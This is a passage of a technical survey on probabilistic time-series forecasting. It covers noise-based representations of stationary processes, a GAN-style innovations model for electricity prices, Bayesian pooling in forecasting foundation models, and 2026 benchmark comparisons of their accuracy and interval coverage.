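Lee and Ren propose treating the miss rate as a function of the history and limiting the overall size of that function. Suppose a method misses nothing after half of all histories and misses 20 per cent after the other half. Its average miss rate is 10 per cent, but the root mean square, which penalises unevenness, is 14 per cent. Limiting the root mean square to 10 per cent would rule this method out. Lee and Ren apply the limit to miss rates averaged over nearby histories, and their guarantee is exact for any sample size and any distribution. It requires independent cases, though, so it is only a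 guide for a single time series.

### Turning the series into noise and back

Another approach assumes that the series is a fixed function of independent random numbers. These inputs are repeated draws from one known distribution, even though the histories of the series never repeat. In 1958 Norbert Wiener and Gopinath Kallianpur conjectured that every stationary process can be written this way. An encoder would turn the present and past values into noise v(t), independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and a decoder would rebuild the series exactly from the present and past noise.

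In the running example, the encoder is v(t) = Φ(x(t) − 0.8x(t−1)). If the series moves from 2 to 2.3, the noise value is Φ(0.7) = 0.758, which is the PIT of that outcome. The decoder turns each noise value back into a shock and adds up the shocks with weights 1, 0.8, 0.64 and so on. To forecast, we encode the history, draw new uniform numbers for the future and run the decoder. If the latest value is 2 and the number drawn is 0.3, the shock is −0.52 and the simulated next value is 0.8 × 2 − 0.52 = 1.08. Repeating this thousands of times gives a sample from the conditional distribution, or from the distribution of whole paths.

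Murray Rosenblatt showed that the conjecture is false, even for simple Markov chains. Suppose it rains with probability 0.3 after a dry day and 0.6 after a wet one. Given the history, tomorrow can only be wet or dry, so v(t) has at most two possible values and can't be uniform. A different noise distribution wouldn't help, because the two values would have probabilities 0.3 and 0.7 after a dry day but 0.6 and 0.4 after a wet one, so the noise would depend on the past. According to Tong and Wang, nobody has found general conditions under which an exact representation exists.

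Rosenblatt also considered a weaker requirement, in which the decoder's output only needs the same probability distribution as the series. For the weather chain, one such decoder makes today wet if v(t) is below 0.3, dry if v(t) is 0.6 or above, and the same as yesterday otherwise. Its output depends only on the most recent noise value outside the middle range, and the resulting sequence has exactly the right transition probabilities. Rosenblatt proved that finite Markov chains generally have such a weak representation if they have no perfectly predictable part.

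Tong and Wang train a neural encoder and decoder against two other networks, called discriminators. One discriminator compares the encoder's output with computer-generated uniform noise, and the other compares the decoder's output with the real series. Training reduces a weighted sum of the two differences.

Their argument that the resulting forecasts are correct assumes ideal training, in which both differences disappear, and an encoder that loses no information about the history. These conditions are not quite enough. In the running example, replacing each noise value v with 1 − v, which is also uniform, and keeping the original decoder would turn the output into −x(t). This mirror image has the same distribution as x(t) because the series is symmetric around 0. Both differences would still be zero, but after a 2 the forecast would centre on −1.6 instead of 1.6. The proof therefore also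 requires the decoder's output to have the right distribution given the actual history, which comparing the overall distributions doesn't ensure. Training the decoder to reproduce the series itself, by squared error, would exclude the mirror image, but an exact reconstruction isn't always possible.

Real-time electricity prices in New York change every five minutes and can jump by hundreds of dollars. Traders must submit bids 30 to 75 minutes ahead, so Tong and Wang forecast the Long Island price 60 minutes ahead. The inputs were recent prices on Long Island and in New York City, the day-ahead price and total demand. They planned to retrain the model weekly on the previous 30 days of data, and tested it on one month from each season. The closest competing method was DeepVAR, a recurrent neural network for several related series.

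| Month | CRPS, innovations model | CRPS, DeepVAR | Coverage error of 50% intervals, innovations model | Coverage error of 50% intervals, DeepVAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 13.26 | 14.07 | 2.6 points | 5.0 points |
| October 2023 | 10.95 | 12.61 | 3.9 points | 3.3 points |
| January 2024 | 12.19 | 13.14 | 3.6 points | 1.6 points |
| April 2024 | 5.31 | 5.94 | 2.1 points | 4.2 points |

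The innovations model lowered the CRPS by between 6 and 13 per cent, but DeepVAR's intervals had better coverage in October and January. These results suggest a learned sampler can work on a difficult series, though they cover only one location and one horizon. The published comparison has no simple benchmark, such as repeating the latest price with resampled errors. It also scores each date separately, so it does not test the whole paths a sampler can produce.

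### Pooling across many series

A forecaster with a short record can also use patterns that repeat in other series. This assumes that the new series comes from the same population of processes as the others. Time-series foundation models are neural networks that developers train once on a huge collection of series and then apply to new ones without further training. This is known as zero-shot forecasting.

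*Timestral* (2026), a report on a family of models from the French company Mistral, describes the training data as a prior over processes. An ideal network would forecast with

p(future | history) = ∫ p(future | history, f) p(f | history) df,

where f is a process that could have generated the series. This is the Bayesian predictive distribution, with whole processes in place of the parameters of one family. In training, the network sees a history from some process and has to forecast the continuation. If the penalty is the log score, the best possible network issues this predictive distribution. If it is the pinball loss, the best network issues the distribution's quantiles at each future date.

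Suppose half the training series follow the running example and half follow the same rule with coefficient −0.8. A new series starts with 2 and then 1.5. The first rule implies a shock of −0.1 and the second a shock of 3.1, so by Bayes' rule the first has a probability of 99 per cent. The forecast for the next value is a mixture of two normal distributions, one with mean 1.2 and weight 99 per cent, the other with mean −1.2 and weight 1 per cent. Two values are enough to tell the rules apart because the training series have narrowed the possibilities to two. If the new series were independent noise, neither rule would be right and a longer history would not help. *Timestral* notes that too much unpredictable variation in the training collection makes forecasts too wide even for regular series, and too little makes them overconfident.

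Many of the series used to train pretrained forecasting models are synthetic, and some come from the same parametric families that the user no longer has to choose. Synthetic series, including autoregressions and moving averages, made up 20 per cent of the training data for Google's TimesFM. Amazon's Chronos took 10 per cent of its training data from a Gaussian-process generator, and a single synthetic generator supplied 57.5 per cent for Datadog's Toto 2.0. Mistral trained Timestral first on synthetic series alone and then on a mixture of real and synthetic series. The Chronos-2 paper reports that a version trained without real data was only slightly worse than the full model.

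### What each form of output can answer

Foundation models produce forecasts in four forms. The second column shows how many models use each form, out of the 53 in the survey by Perez-Diaz and colleagues, which runs to October 2025.

| Output | Models | What it answers directly | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point values | 28 | The expected value for each date and the expected total, if the points are means | All probabilities |
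| Quantiles at fixed levels | 7 | Intervals for a single date | Events beyond the outermost levels, and questions about a whole path |
| A parametric distribution for each date | 7 | The probability of any range on a single date | Questions about a whole path; the tails depend on the family |
| Sampled paths | 11 | Totals, maxima, first crossings of a threshold and long runs | Rare events, unless the sample is very large |

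Developers have since moved towards quantiles. Meyer, Sole and colleagues (2026) report in *t0* that most models now output them at fixed levels, because sampling adds a step and so takes more computation. Chronos originally sampled paths, but its successors, Chronos-Bolt and Chronos-2, output quantiles. Their developers reported better accuracy and much faster forecasts.

A user who needs paths has to add the dependence between dates, usually with a copula, which is a joint distribution for uniform numbers. The user draws dependent uniform numbers, one for each date, and converts each into a value through that date's quantiles. The quantiles don't determine the copula, so the user has to estimate it from past errors or another source. If a model issues quantiles only from 0.1 to 0.9, the value that the outcome exceeds one time in a hundred depends on a guess about the shape of the tail.

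### Comparisons in 2026

GIFT-Eval is the best-known ranking of foundation models. Its main score is labelled CRPS, but *Instance-Adaptive Prompts as Context for Time-Series Foundation Models* (2026) defines it as the average pinball loss at nine levels from 0.1 to 0.9, scaled to the size of the data. The organisers divide each result by that of the seasonal naive method and take a geometric average over 97 test sets. Meyer and colleagues report 0.4738 for the larger of their two models, less than half the loss of the seasonal naive method. This score placed the model third among zero-shot models in September 2026, within 4 per cent of the best. In October, the two largest Timestral models took first and second place on GIFT-Eval and two other benchmarks. The larger has 209 million parameters, and the smaller, with 123 million, outperformed rivals with billions of parameters.

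These rankings barely measure how well models forecast rare events, because a model could be wrong about everything beyond the 10 and 90 per cent quantiles without any effect on its score. They also average over very different series. In *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026), TimesFM 3.0 had the lowest point error on most of eight structural types of series, but on one type its error at medium horizons was 17 per cent higher than Chronos-2's.

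*Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models* (Michael, Symeonides and Trihinas, 2026) tests the accuracy and interval coverage of six foundation models on vehicle counts at a Romanian junction, Polish electricity demand and the daily price of a fund that tracks the S&P 500. The first two data sets were too recent or too obscure for the models to have seen them in training.

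The foundation models were most clearly ahead in accuracy on electricity. Twelve hours ahead, the best three had average percentage errors of about 3.9 per cent, compared with 14 per cent for an ARIMA model of fixed order. For the next day's share price, a random walk with a trend had an error of 0.79 per cent and the best foundation model 0.80 per cent. A year ahead, the foundation model TiRex had an error of 8.3 per cent and the random walk 9.7 per cent.

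Accuracy and coverage often did not go together. In traffic forecasts ten seconds ahead, TimesFM was one of the two most accurate models, and its intervals had almost the right coverage. The table shows how often the 80 per cent intervals contained the vehicle count in second-by-second forecasts of the next 30 minutes.

| Model | Coverage of nominal 80% intervals |
|---|---|
| TimesFM | 7% |
| PatchTST, a network trained on the traffic data itself | 10% |
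| Moirai-2.0 | 24% |
| Toto | within about 7 points of 80% |
| Chronos-2 and TiRex | within 6 points of 80% |

The traffic record has only 7,478 observations, enough for just two test windows at this horizon, so the exact figures are uncertain. The pattern was similar on the share prices, where the intervals of TimesFM and Moirai-2.0 also became less reliable at longer horizons, while those of TiRex and Chronos-2 held up best. Michael and colleagues attribute the differences to the models' architectures, but the models also differ in training data, size and form of output, and the study did not vary these separately.

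The same models rank differently on other benchmarks. In *LiveHouse-TS*, which scores forecasts on ten continually updated data sets, Moirai-2.0 gave the best probabilistic forecasts, while an earlier TimesFM, version 2.5, excelled mainly at point forecasts. Rob Hyndman cautions in *Evaluating time series foundation model claims* that a model with a small lead on a leaderboard may still be the wrong choice if it runs ten times more slowly or does badly on new data. A forecaster with a few hundred past values of the target series can check a model's coverage on them directly and, if the intervals are too narrow, use the errors from that check for a conformal correction.
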